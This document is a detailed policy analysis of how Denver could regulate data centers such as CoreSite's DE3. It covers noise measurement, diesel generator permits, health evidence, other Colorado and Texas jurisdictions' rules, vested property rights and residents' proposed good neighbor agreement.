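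The health department enforces the code, and the police can too. After a complaint, an investigator tries to measure the noise and, if it is over the limit, orders the owner to fix it. The department can require a compliance plan and take further action if the owner misses the deadline. Since the update, residents can complain anonymously, and nobody has to testify about how the noise affected them. For construction noise, a resident can submit a time-stamped video, but a data center's hum still has to be measured with a meter.

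The code has 18 exemptions, including emergency sirens and snow removal. It is unclear whether any of them covers a generator running during a power cut, and a routine test would be harder to excuse as an emergency.

The process starts with a complaint, after the equipment is already in place. The city's summary of the code does not mention any requirement to model a building's noise before construction. It also gives limits only in dBA, which is a poor measure of some kinds of hum.

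### Why a hum can disturb people within the limit

A dBA reading gives low-pitched sound less weight because human ears are less sensitive to it. The weighting comes from an old hearing curve for pure tones and is only a limited guide to how people perceive noise, according to *Practical Ranges of Loudness Levels of Various Types of Environmental Noise*.

Nelson (2025), in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, measured a continuous tone in a residential area near data centers in Prince William County, Virginia. The tone was at 55 hertz, the second-lowest A on a piano. It averaged 51 decibels outdoors and, by his estimate, 39 indoors, because house walls block little sound at that pitch. The indoor level counts as only 14 dBA, and the same 25-decibel deduction puts the outdoor level at about 26 dBA. If the neighborhood's other noise were exactly at Denver's night limit of 50 dBA, adding this tone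 would raise the reading by less than 0.1 dBA.

Nelson thought residents could probably hear the tone indoors and might find it annoying. But he judged indoor levels tolerable overall and found that the data centers' apparent low-frequency noise did not exceed the county's criteria. A single measurement could not separate the data centers' noise from traffic noise. An investigator near DE3 would face the same problem because Interstate 70 and freight trains are close by.

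*Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that an official in neighboring Loudoun County saw readings of 51 to 53 dBA at a home's property line. The readings were below the local limit of 55, but residents complained of hum and vibration. Denver would allow those levels by day but not at night. The Loudoun campus runs gas turbines continuously, though, which DE3 will not do. The paper also describes a hum in Chandler, Arizona, at 630 to 1,000 hertz, a middle pitch that dBA readings capture well. The problem there may have been that the hum was a single steady note.

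There is little evidence on how many people such noise affects, and *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) found few systematic studies. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound* describes a Dutch survey of almost 4,000 people in which 7% were highly annoyed by low humming, such as from ventilators, compared with 13% to 22% for sources such as traffic and neighbors. Long exposure to low-frequency noise can impair reasoning and well-being, according to *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), another memo for Colorado's legislature. It is unclear whether DE3 will be loud enough to have that effect.

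### DE3's generators and their permit

The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Construction Permit* (2025) for DE3 covers 14 Kohler diesel engines of 5,040 horsepower each. CoreSite had installed six by late June 2026 and expects to have all 14 when the building is fully fitted out. The 14 engines together could deliver about 53 MW of mechanical power, nearly three times DE3's 18 MW. Spare engines and the cooling system's needs explain some of that gap, but it is unclear what explains the rest.

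The permit sets these main limits:

- Each engine can run for up to 500 hours a year in total.
- Each can run for up to 25 of those hours for testing and maintenance, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with no more than two engines on at once.
- All the engines together can burn up to 181,679 gallons of diesel a year.
- They can emit up to 24.9 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone.

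The fuel limit is much stricter than the 500 hours. An engine at full load burns 241.8 gallons an hour, so the limit allows about 751 engine-hours, or 54 hours for each of the 14 engines. At half load, it allows about 95 hours each.

The testing limit of 25 hours a year applies to each engine separately, so DE3's 14 engines could run for a combined 350 hours. If CoreSite tested them one at a time, neighbors could hear a generator for almost an hour a day on average. CoreSite says generators at its other sites run for as few as 10 hours a year on average, which would mean a combined 140 hours at DE3.

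The two-engine limit does not apply during an outage. All 14 engines running together would be about 8 decibels louder than two, and this could happen in the middle of the night.

#### Why the engines are not cleaner

Federal standards sort diesel engines into tiers, and DE3's are Tier 2. Most backup generators at US data centers are also Tier 2, according to Capital & Main's *As States Spend Millions to Woo Data Centers*. For generators of this size, the newer Tier 4 standard allows roughly a tenth as much nitrogen oxide. Residents asked CoreSite for cleaner engines.

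The state's permit classifies the area as a "Cumulatively Impacted Community," so the engines need "reasonably available" pollution controls. The division decided that meeting the Tier 2 standards was enough.

The permit also keeps the whole facility under 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so that it avoids the stricter rules for major polluters. Testing every engine for 25 hours at full load would produce about 11.6 tons in total, nearly half the limit. If the state treats CoreSite's campus as one facility, the company will have to fit any extra generators for its next two buildings under the same limit, install cleaner engines or accept the stricter rules.

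The two sides also disagree about where the generators are. Capital & Main's reporter described them lining the building, yards from the unfinished senior housing. CoreSite's spokesperson said they are "positioned toward the center of the facility" to reduce neighbors' exposure. The working group could settle this by checking a site plan and measuring the distance from the generators to the housing.

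### What the health evidence can and cannot tell residents

Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as carcinogenic, but that classification does not indicate how much risk a few hours of generator testing would add. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech, says fine particles can cause harm even at levels below national air quality standards.

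That study is the source of a widely repeated estimate that US data centers could cause about 600,000 asthma cases a year. Vilonen and colleagues more precisely call these "asthma symptom cases", and also give a figure of 1,300 premature deaths. One person can have symptoms many times, so the estimate does not mean that 600,000 people would develop asthma.

The researchers modeled the pollution linked to data centers and estimated the illness it could cause, rather than counting patients. The model includes power plants as well as on-site generators, so much of the harm may occur far from any data center. DE3's effect depends on how long its engines run, where the wind carries the exhaust and who breathes it, so the national average of 150 cases per data center (600,000 cases divided by roughly 4,000 data centers) would be meaningless as an estimate for DE3.

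CoreSite told Marketplace (2025) that DE3 would not significantly affect local air quality, because the permit allows the generators to run only in blackouts or short daytime tests. That is probably right on an ordinary day, but a long outage could do more harm, particularly to people with asthma in the senior housing or the clinic. GES residents already breathe more toxic air pollution than people in 93% of Colorado's census tracts, Capital & Main reported. Residents have asked CoreSite to measure its emissions and conduct an independent health study, which would show DE3's local effects far better than the national estimate can.

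### Rules Denver could adopt

Campaigners want strict limits on diesel generators, and the residents' "Good Neighbor" proposal lists "constant noise" among its concerns, according to El Semanario (2026). Most of the more specific ideas below come from acoustics specialists and practice elsewhere.

#### Acoustic studies before approval

Denver could require developers to predict noise at the nearest homes before the city approves a building, because moving a cooling tower is much cheaper during design than after installation. The Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* (2025) describes a lack of clear noise codes as a problem for developers too, since they do not know what to design for.

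A noise study should cover the full site at night, with separate results for a power outage. Three equally noisy buildings would be about 5 decibels louder than one at the same distance, so a developer that studied only the first phase could pass and later exceed the limit. The city should also require measurements after the building opens, when the computers are busy enough to need most of the cooling.

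#### Continuous monitoring

The AI Now Institute recommends regular monitoring, a complaint process and fines large enough to deter violations. Permanent meters would record noise that stops before an investigator arrives. But a single meter beside DE3 would also record trucks and trains. Nelson dealt with this by comparing readings from meters at different distances from the data centers, and Denver could do the same. The city could also require operators to log when fans and generators run, so that investigators can match a noise to a machine.

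#### Limits on low-frequency noise

Denver could add a limit in dBC, a scale that gives low-pitched sound much more weight than dBA does. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* describes some approaches in which a gap of more than 20 decibels between the dBC and dBA readings counts as a sign of low-frequency noise, and the limits are 65 dBC by day and 60 dBC at night.

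Those limits might not help much, because Nelson's rough estimates of the data centers' contribution in Virginia were 53 and 58 dBC, which would have met even the night limit. Many other buildings could violate a stricter limit. *Quieted City Sounds during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Montreal* found that the gap between dBC and dBA widened, though researchers had expected it to shrink as traffic fell, and traced the noise to ventilation and cooling systems at hotels, a museum and an opera house. Nelson warned of similar "false positives".

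Denver could avoid some of this by applying the limit only to data centers. It could also add a penalty for steady tones, for example by counting a 48 dBA hum as 53 dBA. That would cover middle-pitched hums like Chandler's, which a low-frequency limit would miss.

#### Quieter equipment

The city could require sound walls, silencers or enclosures around generators, as Tempe, Arizona, does. These measures are easy to inspect, but they may not make a site quiet enough. WAND-TV's *Aurora residents say data center noise is disrupting daily life* reported that residents of Aurora, Illinois, were still complaining of a constant hum in July 2026 despite efforts to reduce it. The operator, CyrusOne (2026), planned to start installing a permanent wall and silencers around its rooftop chillers in August, so the July complaints do not show how well the finished work performs. Requiring both the equipment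 and a noise limit would be safer for Denver than requiring the equipment alone.

#### Shorter and better-announced tests

DE3's permit already limits tests to daytime. For new data centers, the city could narrow the hours further, ban weekend tests and limit the total time that at least one generator on the site is running. That limit would keep 25 hours per engine from adding up to 350 hours for the neighbors. Denver could also require several days' notice and bar tests on days when health officials warn of high ozone.

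Pueblo, another Colorado city, treats more than six hours of generator testing a month as non-emergency use, according to *Chapter 13* of its code. That adds up to 72 hours a year, so DE3's state permit is much stricter.

Denver should also decide whether generators can run to relieve the power grid. Vilonen and colleagues report that the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2025 that backup generators could do this for up to 50 hours a year under a financial arrangement. DE3's permit prohibits this use unless CoreSite notifies the state and meets Tier 4 standards. A city rule could apply the same conditions to every new data center.

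#### Cleaner engines

A Tier 4 requirement would cut pollution during outages as well as tests. Similar controls are already in use or planned in Colorado. A draft permit from the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment (2026) for a site in Douglas County includes equipment to remove nitrogen oxides on 15 of 19 diesel engines. That equipment has to be hot to work well, so it may do little during a short test without load. It also does not remove fine particles, which require a separate filter. Denver would reduce pollution more by limiting actual emissions, including during startup, than by requiring Tier 4 certification.

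For DE3, an agreement may be quicker than an ordinance. CoreSite said in the spring that it had begun city-sponsored mediation with residents, and in June that it was still working toward a good neighbor agreement. The eight generators it had not installed by June are an obvious subject for those talks, because choosing a cleaner engine costs less than replacing one.

#### Batteries

Batteries produce no exhaust and little noise, but they can run only for a limited time. Running DE3's 18 MW of computers for four hours would take 72 megawatt-hours of storage, and a full day would take 432, not counting cooling. Four hours would cover many outages, but hospitals and emergency services that rent space in a data center need it to keep running through the rare long one. Denver could require enough batteries for short outages and allow diesel only when an outage outlasts them. The generators would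 still need testing, but they would run in fewer outages.

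## What rules have other governments adopted after a similar review?

Reviews elsewhere have produced very different rules. Boulder County, northwest of Denver, now bans data centers above 50 kilowatts. CoreSite DE3's capacity is 360 times that limit. Weld County, to the northeast, has no size limit. In Fort Worth, Texas, an expert commission produced recommendations in three months, but they remain advice to the city council.

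Denver is one of nearly 500 US communities that had paused or banned data centers by October 2026, according to KGTV. That is only a little over 1% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. Denver, which has 46 data centers, counts once in that total, as does a small town. Berthoud, a town north of Denver, joined the list in September when its trustees voted 5-2 for a one-year pause (Heltzell, 2026, *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*). The few places that have finished a review or come close are the most useful examples for Denver.

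| Government | Status in early December 2026 | Size rule | Could a developer build another DE3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder County | Adopted in November | Ban above 50 kilowatts | No |
| Logan County | In force since February | Special permit from 1 MW | Possibly, with a permit |
| Weld County | Adopted in April | None | Possibly, on industrial land |
| Larimer County | Draft | Ban from 30 MW | Not with evaporative cooling |
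| Fort Worth | Recommendations only | None | Not with evaporative cooling |

### Colorado's counties

#### Boulder County's 50-kilowatt limit

Boulder County stopped taking data center applications on 2 June 2026 and adopted its rules 161 days later, on 10 November. The vote was unanimous and ended the moratorium, according to *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (VandenEinde, 2026). The rules define data centers as a separate land use, allow them only in two industrial districts and require a special review for even the smallest, according to Boulder County's *DC-26-0003*. The limit applies to "IT energy", which makes it clearer than DE3's 18 MW figure, which may or may not include cooling.

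Boulder County's code, like Denver's, did not define data centers. Commissioner Claire Levy warned that without a definition, the county might "be forced to allow these uses despite unacceptable impacts", according to the county's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026).

County staff first proposed a limit of 75 kilowatts, which they equated with the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes. That estimate is far too low, apparently because they confused 75 kilowatts with 75 kilowatt-hours, which a data center of that size would use in one hour. Over a full day, it would use as much energy as 60 homes by the county's own figure for a home, and a data center at the final limit of 50 kilowatts would use as much as 40. Both limits are still tiny for a data center, since a single rack of the newest AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts.

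A limit this low would have a much bigger effect in Denver. Boulder County's rules cover only unincorporated land, so a company can still apply to a city in the county if that city's rules allow it. Denver is both a city and a county, so the same limit would apply everywhere in it.

Denver's legal authority also differs from that of Colorado counties. Counties get their land use powers from state law, as Phillips County (2026) acknowledged when it paused data centers in February. Denver has "home rule", a power under the state constitution to govern local matters itself.

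#### Permits in Logan and Weld counties

Logan County, on the Nebraska border, chose a demanding permit process over a ban. In 2025 it had adopted a 180-day pause on data centers, batteries, solar and wind. Commissioners said they would lift each part of the pause as they finished the rules for it, according to county minutes. The data center rules took effect on 17 February 2026, so that part of the pause should have ended then.

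The county now requires a special use permit for any data center of 1 MW or more. Applicants must study the effects on roads, wildlife, flooding and county services, carry liability insurance and notify every property owner within a mile, according to Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado*. They must also send their plans to the US Department of War, although the article says the county has no active military installations. The likely reason is the area's Minuteman missile silos. Pagosa Daily Post's *BIG PIVOTS* reports that a county commissioner raised concerns about data centers near them.

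The Law Week article, written by lawyers, calls Logan's rules a template for other local governments, and Colorado Counties, Inc. offers them as a model in its *Sample regulations by county*. Many of the requirements suit farmland better than a city, but the one-mile notice could work in Denver. It would reach thousands of property owners around a site like DE3, though the city would have to extend it to reach renters. Most of the other rules require applicants to submit information, so approval depends heavily on how the commissioners judge it. They may soon have a hard case, because a developer has proposed a large data center on about 4,000 acres in the county.

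Weld County's commissioners approved looser rules in April 2026. Data centers can have any electrical load, but they need proof of a water supply and a letter from a utility agreeing to supply power. The county bars them from agricultural land, requires a special review in its lightest industrial zone, and requires only a site plan review in the two heavier zones.

Weld County also set a noise limit of 65 dBC at the property line. Denver has no dBC limit. Weld's limit may not prevent much hum, because Nelson's estimates for the Virginia data centers were well under it. However, he measured near homes, not at the data centers' boundaries.

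#### Larimer County's draft

Larimer County, north of Boulder County, has taken longer. Its commissioners adopted a moratorium on 27 January 2026, extended it to 25 August, and in July extended it again to 25 February 2027, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations*. By then it will have lasted about 13 months.

The county released draft rules in October and took comments until 24 November. Its planning commission is due to consider them on 16 December, and the county commissioners on 11 January 2027. The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026) and the county's own guide to the draft describe these main rules:

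- The county would ban data centers with a peak demand of 30 MW or more. Those from 10 MW up to 30 MW would need a special review, and those from 1 MW up to 10 MW a simpler one.
- Data centers would have to be at least 1,000 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, parks and "disproportionately impacted communities".
- They could not use evaporative cooling, and their water usage effectiveness (WUE) could not exceed 0.8.
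- At least 80% of their power would have to be renewable.
- Developers would have to study noise before and after construction and meet limits on both high and low frequencies.
- Backup generators would have to be the lowest-emitting available and could run only for emergencies and maintenance.

Larimer County took the 30 MW figure from Colorado's failed bill, SB26-102. The bill would have imposed extra requirements on data centers above that size, but Larimer's draft would ban them. DE3, at 18 MW, would fall below the limit. CoreSite's full campus, at 66 MW, would exceed it if the county counted its buildings together.

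In Denver, Larimer's 1,000-foot distance rule would matter more than its size limit. CoreSite's site would be about 770 feet across if it were square, so homes along any edge would rule out all of it. Few industrial sites in a built-up city are that far from every home, park and school, so a rule like Larimer's could amount to a ban.

Larimer's guide mistakenly states that a higher water usage effectiveness (WUE) ratio means a more efficient data center, when a lower ratio does. The limit may have little effect, because a data center without evaporative cooling should have a WUE far below 0.8.

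The renewable power rule is also unclear about data centers that buy from an existing utility. County staff said such a data center would be subject to that utility's mix of power sources, but not whether it would be disqualified or excused from the rule if the utility falls short of 80%. The county would require developers to report possible effects on other customers' bills, but like Denver, it cannot set utility rates and so could not prevent an increase.

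In a Larimer County survey, 94% of 6,677 respondents said they would not support a data center in the county. People with strong views are more likely to answer such surveys, so the share among all residents could be lower. The county still chose to allow smaller data centers, partly because they can support emergency dispatch and cell networks. Denver's working group may face a similar choice if many residents ask for a complete ban.

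### Aurora's cooling rule without a moratorium

Aurora, Denver's eastern neighbor, considered an indefinite moratorium on data centers in October 2026 but does not appear to have voted on one. Mayor Mike Coffman canceled a special meeting on the moratorium because the measure lacked the votes to pass (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*).

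Aurora has banned evaporative cooling at future data centers, so a city can adopt at least one strict rule without pausing new data centers indefinitely. Like Denver, Aurora has home rule, but it also runs its own water utility, so its council has more control over water than Denver's does.

### Fort Worth's expert commission

Fort Worth's review is the most similar to Denver's, because the city asked an appointed group for advice. City staff had already proposed rules on 2 June 2026. The zoning commission supported stronger regulation but could not agree on the details, and in July it voted 7-4 against the proposal (Lopez, 2026, *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules, return ordinance to Fort Worth*).

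Fort Worth's city council created an expert commission on data centers on 11 August. The commission's first report was due on 3 November (Lenzen, 2026, *Newly formed commission set to advise Fort Worth on data center regulations*). It delivered its final report on 10 November (Fort Worth Business Press, 2026, *Data center commission delivers recommendations to City Council*).

| | Fort Worth's commission | Denver's working group |
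|---|---|---|
| Members | 11, plus a non-voting chair | 26 |
| Who chose them | The chair, a professor of environmental studies | The mayor and council |
| Council members | None | 3 in the May plan |
| Data center industry | 1 | 1 in the May plan |
| Utilities and unions | None | 4 in the May plan |
| Time from the council's decision to final advice | 91 days | About a year |

Fort Worth's commission relied much more on technical experts than Denver's working group. Its members included two engineering professors, an engineering consultant and an executive of QTS Data Centers, alongside community organizers and a Sierra Club representative. Outside academics wrote research briefs, which the members discussed at six meetings between 4 September and 27 October. Council members suggested candidates for the five community seats, but the chair made the final choice. Denver's May plan had only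 one seat for a subject expert and ten for residents and advocacy groups.

The Fort Worth commission also had a staff proposal to work from. Of its 19 recommendations, eight continue what the city already does, five build on that proposal and six are new, according to the City of Fort Worth. Denver's group has no published draft and must run a wider public process, so comparing their speed is a little unfair to Denver. But Denver could save time by having its staff draft the technical parts, such as a definition, while the group meets.

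#### Distance and noise

The commission recommended keeping data centers at least 350 feet from homes and other sensitive places, and farther away if the buildings are tall. Staff had proposed 250 feet. Fort Worth's current industrial rules require only 50 feet next to a one- or two-family house.

Lopez (2026) reported in *Fort Worth OKs $10B data center site plan with more green space* that, while the commission was still being set up, the council approved a $10 billion data center project on the condition that it be 300 feet from homes, up from 150. The project got a smaller buffer than the commission recommended less than three months later. Denver's moratorium prevents this from happening with new projects while its working group meets.

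If DE3 is 75 feet from a nursing home, as one speaker said, a 350-foot rule would not have allowed it there. But distance alone may not solve the noise problem. Ten cooling units that together produce 70 dBA at 75 feet would produce about 57 dBA at 350 feet, 7 dBA over Denver's usual night limit for homes. At Larimer's 1,000 feet, they would produce about 48 dBA and meet the limit.

The commission also called for a noise standard specific to data centers, with ways to check and enforce it, and a pilot study of low-frequency noise at existing sites. The city's summary gives no decibel limits. Fort Worth has a larger gap in its noise rules than Denver, because it exempts industrial districts from its maximum sound levels.

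The commission supported the staff's other proposals to protect nearby homes. These included acoustic barriers 1.5 times as tall as rooftop cooling equipment, according to FOX 4's *Fort Worth considers data center zoning rules in response to residents' concerns*. FOX 4 reported that generators would have to be 350 feet from residential areas, while Courier Texas' *Fort Worth wants to know your thoughts on data centers* put the distance at 300 feet.

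#### Cooling

Fort Worth's council created the commission on 11 August and, the same day, adopted utility standards that require new data centers to use closed-loop cooling. Closed-loop systems can still evaporate water, so the commission's wording, which calls for systems that are both closed-loop and "non-evaporative", is stricter.

The one exception would let data centers use water to help with cooling, for example on very hot days, if the water came from on-site storage and they needed no extra capacity from the city's supply. Denver could use the same idea to allow hybrid cooling without adding to demand on summer afternoons.

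The City of Fort Worth estimates that a data center on 100 acres uses 4 million to 6 million gallons of water a month with evaporative cooling and 300,000 to 1 million with a closed loop. Those figures are a poor basis for predicting water use by land area in Denver, because the DE3 data center alone could average about 3.5 million gallons a month on part of a 13.6-acre site.

#### Power

Under the commission's two electricity recommendations, only companies that want city incentives would have to submit a standard technical fact sheet and make power grid commitments that the city could verify. Texas regulators and the grid operator control the rest of electricity policy.

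This approach would have had little effect on DE3, which CoreSite built without a tax break. Denver would have to put its energy requirements in a permit or building code for them to apply to companies that build without one.

#### A slower path to a moratorium

Fort Worth got its experts' advice before it could pause data center applications. Texas law requires two public hearings and written findings for a moratorium, which lasts 90 days and can be extended for another 90. The council cannot adopt one until February 2027 and will need a supermajority. It would then have to wait two years before imposing another on data centers.

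Denver passed a one-year moratorium first and can extend it if the review runs late. Fort Worth's process puts more pressure on the city to finish its rules, but developers can keep applying in the meantime. A Texas moratorium would not stop projects with zoning applications already filed.

### What Denver might take from these cases

Denver will most likely adopt a separate definition of data centers and require some form of review before approving them. All the counties that have adopted rules require a review, and Larimer's draft does too. Denver also seems likely to restrict evaporative cooling, since Aurora, Larimer and Fort Worth have each adopted, drafted or recommended a restriction.

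It is much harder to predict whether Denver will set a size limit. Larimer County had received no applications for data centers when it drafted its ban on large ones, so it was not turning away a known project. Fort Worth already has four data center developments, which brought in more than $83 million in property taxes over five years, and its commission did not recommend a size limit. Denver is closer to Fort Worth in this respect. That may make strict conditions more likely than a citywide ban, but two cases are weak evidence, and GES residents are pushing hard for at least a local ban.

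It is too early to tell whether any of these rules work. Boulder County's are less than a month old, Larimer's are a draft, and Logan has not yet used its rules to decide on a very large project. Bans elsewhere have already been challenged, according to *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control* (Ruby, 2026). Five Dallas council members want a vote on making data centers a separate land use, which would give the city more control over where they go.

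Denver could also adopt its rules in stages, as Fort Worth did with cooling. A short ordinance that defined data centers and required a public hearing would close the gap in the zoning code before the moratorium ends on 21 May 2027. The council could add limits on water, noise and power later. As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed a staged approach.

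## Can new rules reach existing data centers, and could the state override them?

Denver can probably apply new noise limits to CoreSite DE3, but probably not new siting rules, because Colorado law protects owners who build with a city's approval. CoreSite's two unbuilt buildings have weaker protection. The state legislature could also override some of Denver's rules, and lawmakers are drafting new data center bills for the session that opens on 11 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed any rules for existing data centers.

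### What officials have promised about DE3

Councilman Darrell Watson told Denver7 in August that DE3 "will be held accountable" under any new regulations. The mayor's office had been more careful in a February news release, writing that existing data centers and those under construction "may be expected to follow new guidelines once announced", according to The Center Square's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*. That wording commits the city to very little, since guidelines are not necessarily binding.

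Some residents doubt that the city will do anything about DE3, and neither Watson nor the mayor's office has explained which rules the building would have to follow. The type of rule matters because the law treats rules on a building's location very differently from rules on its noise.

### How Colorado protects approved projects

A "vested property right" lets an owner complete and use a development on the terms the city approved, even if the rules later change. The state law on these rights covers home rule cities such as Denver, according to the Colorado Revised Statutes' *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102*. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105*, a city cannot use zoning to block, limit or delay a project that has a vested right, even through a moratorium, unless one of these exceptions applies:

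- The owner agrees.
- Someone discovers a serious hazard on or near the site that nobody could reasonably have found before the approval.
- The city pays the costs the owner has incurred since the approval, with interest.

The hazard exception is unlikely to help in GES. Residents point to the area's Superfund site, where smelters contaminated several neighborhoods, but people knew about the contamination long before CoreSite arrived.

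Paying CoreSite to close DE3 would be very expensive because the payment would include nearly everything the company has spent on the building since the city approved it. The payment would not have to cover any fall in the property's value.

#### Does CoreSite have a vested right?

CoreSite may not have a vested right under the statute. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*, the right comes from an approval "following notice and public hearing", and the city approved DE3 without a hearing. Each local government must also specify which kinds of approval create vested rights, and it is unclear whether Denver's site development plans are among them.

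CoreSite would still have a strong claim to finish and use DE3 under older, court-made law, which *C.R.S. Section 24-68-106* preserves. The City of Louisville, near Boulder, explains that an owner who spends money or starts building because of a city's approval can finish the building and use it as approved. CoreSite has built almost all of DE3 in reliance on Denver's approval, so a court is very unlikely to let the city close it with a new zoning rule.

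#### The two later buildings

CoreSite has not started its second and third buildings, so its claim to those is weaker. It could argue that it prepared the site for all three, including a soil cleanup that cost nearly $743,000, but it probably needed much of that work for DE3. It also bought the land before the city approved the site plan, so it cannot easily argue that the approval led it to buy.

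Even if CoreSite has a statutory right to all three buildings, *C.R.S. Section 24-68-104* normally limits that right to three years. If the city approved the plan in early 2025, the right would end in early 2028, about two years before the company expects to add another building. A longer period would require a development agreement, which the council would have to pass as legislation and voters could challenge in a referendum.

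In May 2026, the council gave older site plans extra time, which could keep CoreSite's plan valid until the second half of 2030 but does not necessarily extend the company's rights under state law. A valid plan fixes a building's position, height, density and access, according to the local development website Naked Denver (2026). Once the plan expires, the developer may have to follow newer zoning rules.

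CoreSite could therefore have a valid city plan from 2028 to 2030 without a vested right under the state statute. The council could write its ordinance to cover any data center that still lacks its permits, including those with valid site plans. City planners already expect the later buildings to go through review under any new rules. CoreSite could sue, but its case would be much weaker than if the city tried to close DE3.

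At a community meeting in February, Espino asked why the city was not discussing "denying building two and three outright". Even if CoreSite has a vested right to build them, the city could stop them by paying compensation, though it has not proposed this. The compensation would be far less than for DE3 because it would mostly cover design and some site preparation. CoreSite could still sue, claiming that the city had taken its property and owed it more.

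Building codes are a simpler way to reach CoreSite's next two buildings. Naked Denver reported that members of Denver's Planning Board worried new codes could force developers with valid site plans into expensive redesigns. That would benefit CoreSite's neighbors, because a limit on water use for cooling would be more likely to apply to the next two buildings if the council put it in the building code instead of the zoning code.

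#### Applications filed before the new rules

State law would favor a developer who applied between the end of the moratorium and the start of the new rules. The Colorado Code's *§ 24-68-102.5. Applications* (2022) generally requires a city to judge a site plan by the rules in force on the day the developer applied. The law allows exceptions, but relying on them would be risky for Denver.

Denver has also given developers extra time before. When it adopted affordable housing requirements in 2022, it exempted pending projects that won final approval by a deadline. The council later voted 10-0 to extend the deadline, as the law firm Brownstein reported in *Denver City Council Approves Extension to Exemption Deadlines Under EHA* (2024). The council could decide against a similar exemption for data centers, but state law would still protect applications already filed.

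### Data centers that no longer fit the zoning

If the council barred data centers within 500 feet of homes, DE3 would probably become "nonconforming", meaning it was legal when the city approved it but would not be allowed as a new project. Cities can try to get rid of nonconforming buildings and uses, leave them alone or do something in between (Garvin, Donegan and Dalton, *Reevaluating Non Conformities*, 2023).

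Denver has mostly been lenient. Its 2010 zoning code created a "compliant" status for legal older structures that do not meet newer standards, such as those for height and setbacks, according to *Structures and Uses* (Quander, 2023). One aim was to make it easier for owners to reuse old buildings. DE3 could almost certainly keep operating under either status.

Expanding a nonconforming use is harder. Under Denver's code, an owner who wants one to take up more floor space in an existing building needs a variance, which is special permission from the Board of Adjustment. But a data center can grow without taking up more floor space. CoreSite could fill DE3's empty rooms with computers and go from six generators to 14, and an older data center downtown could replace its servers with new ones that draw several times as much power.

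To control this kind of growth, the council could define an expansion by megawatts, cooling capacity or number of generators. It would have to allow ordinary upgrades, though, or owners might keep inefficient equipment to avoid a review. A ban on new data centers would make existing ones more valuable, because nobody could build a competitor in the city.

### Rules on how data centers operate

A vested right does not protect an owner from ordinances that are "general in nature" and apply to all property, such as fire and electrical codes. This exception is the strongest legal basis for Watson's promise. Denver's noise limits are an example, and DE3 already has to meet them. If the council lowered the night limit citywide, CoreSite would have to comply, as would factories and nightclubs.

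A noise limit only for data centers would be harder to defend in court than a citywide one, because it would not apply to all property. The statute restricts a "zoning or land use action", and the city could argue that the limit was a health rule instead. CoreSite could respond that a limit it could not meet would have the same effect as a zoning ban. The council has to weigh this legal risk against the politics, since a citywide limit would give many other businesses a reason to oppose it.

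Requiring data centers to report their water use would be much safer legally than forcing them to replace their cooling systems. Most building standards apply only when an owner builds or replaces something, so a new building code that banned evaporative cooling could leave DE3's cooling towers running for decades. Energize Denver is an exception, since it sets energy targets for existing buildings.

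The city could also require data centers to hold an operating license, as it already does for short-term rentals. The license could set conditions on noise, generator tests and reporting, and the city could review them at each renewal. Owners might challenge any condition that made an approved building unusable.

The table shows how far different rules would probably reach. The city has not proposed any of them.

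| Possible rule | DE3 | CoreSite's next two buildings | Older data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special permit with a public hearing | No | Probably | Only for expansions |
| Minimum distance from homes | No | Probably | Only for expansions |
| Cooling standard in the building code | When equipment is replaced | Yes | When equipment is replaced |
| Lower noise limit for the whole city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
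| Lower noise limit for data centers only | Probably, if achievable | Probably | Probably, if achievable |
| Public reporting of water and power use | Probably | Yes | Probably |

### The Good Neighbor Proposal

Residents could get stricter limits on DE3 through an agreement with CoreSite, because vested rights do not prevent changes that the owner accepts. On 13 February 2026 they sent the company a "Good Neighbor" proposal for a binding agreement covering the whole campus. El Semanario (2026) lists its main demands:

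- **Disclosure:** CoreSite would publish regularly updated figures on power, water and generators, and nobody would sign nondisclosure agreements.
- **Power costs:** CoreSite and its customers would pay for every grid upgrade the project required. If it needed a new substation, CoreSite would have to build it before the campus drew more power.
- **Generators:** Engines would have to meet at least the Tier 4 standard, with limits on running time, independent air monitoring at the property line and penalties.
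- **Water:** CoreSite would accept enforceable limits, use as little drinking water as possible and report its use and discharge every month.
- **Customers:** CoreSite would disclose who rents space and for what purpose. It could not support mass surveillance, deportation operations or decision systems for war.
- **Enforcement:** Residents would run an oversight body with access to data, and would have funding for lawyers and technical experts of their choice.

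Residents asked for a written reply by 24 February, the disclosures within 15 days and a meeting to finalize draft terms within 30 days. In late February, CoreSite told The Denver Gazette that it was committed to the city's process for mediating an agreement. In early December, CoreSite's website still described the company as "exploring" an agreement, and no signed version was public.

The two sides are closest on the cost of a substation. CoreSite has said it would pay for one in full, along with related grid upgrades, if it constructs the two later buildings. Generators are harder to agree on because the state has already approved Tier 2 engines and CoreSite has installed several.

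The demand about customers will probably be the hardest to settle. CoreSite expects DE3's customers to include government agencies, and it may have promised some customers confidentiality. The city would also struggle to impose this demand by ordinance, so an agreement is probably the only realistic way for residents to get what they want on this point.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so residents would need an organization able to sue if CoreSite broke the terms. The agreement should also bind any company that later bought the campus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews ten agreements between data center developers and local governments. Denver could also sign the agreement, as those governments did, so that a neighborhood group would not be the only one able to enforce it.

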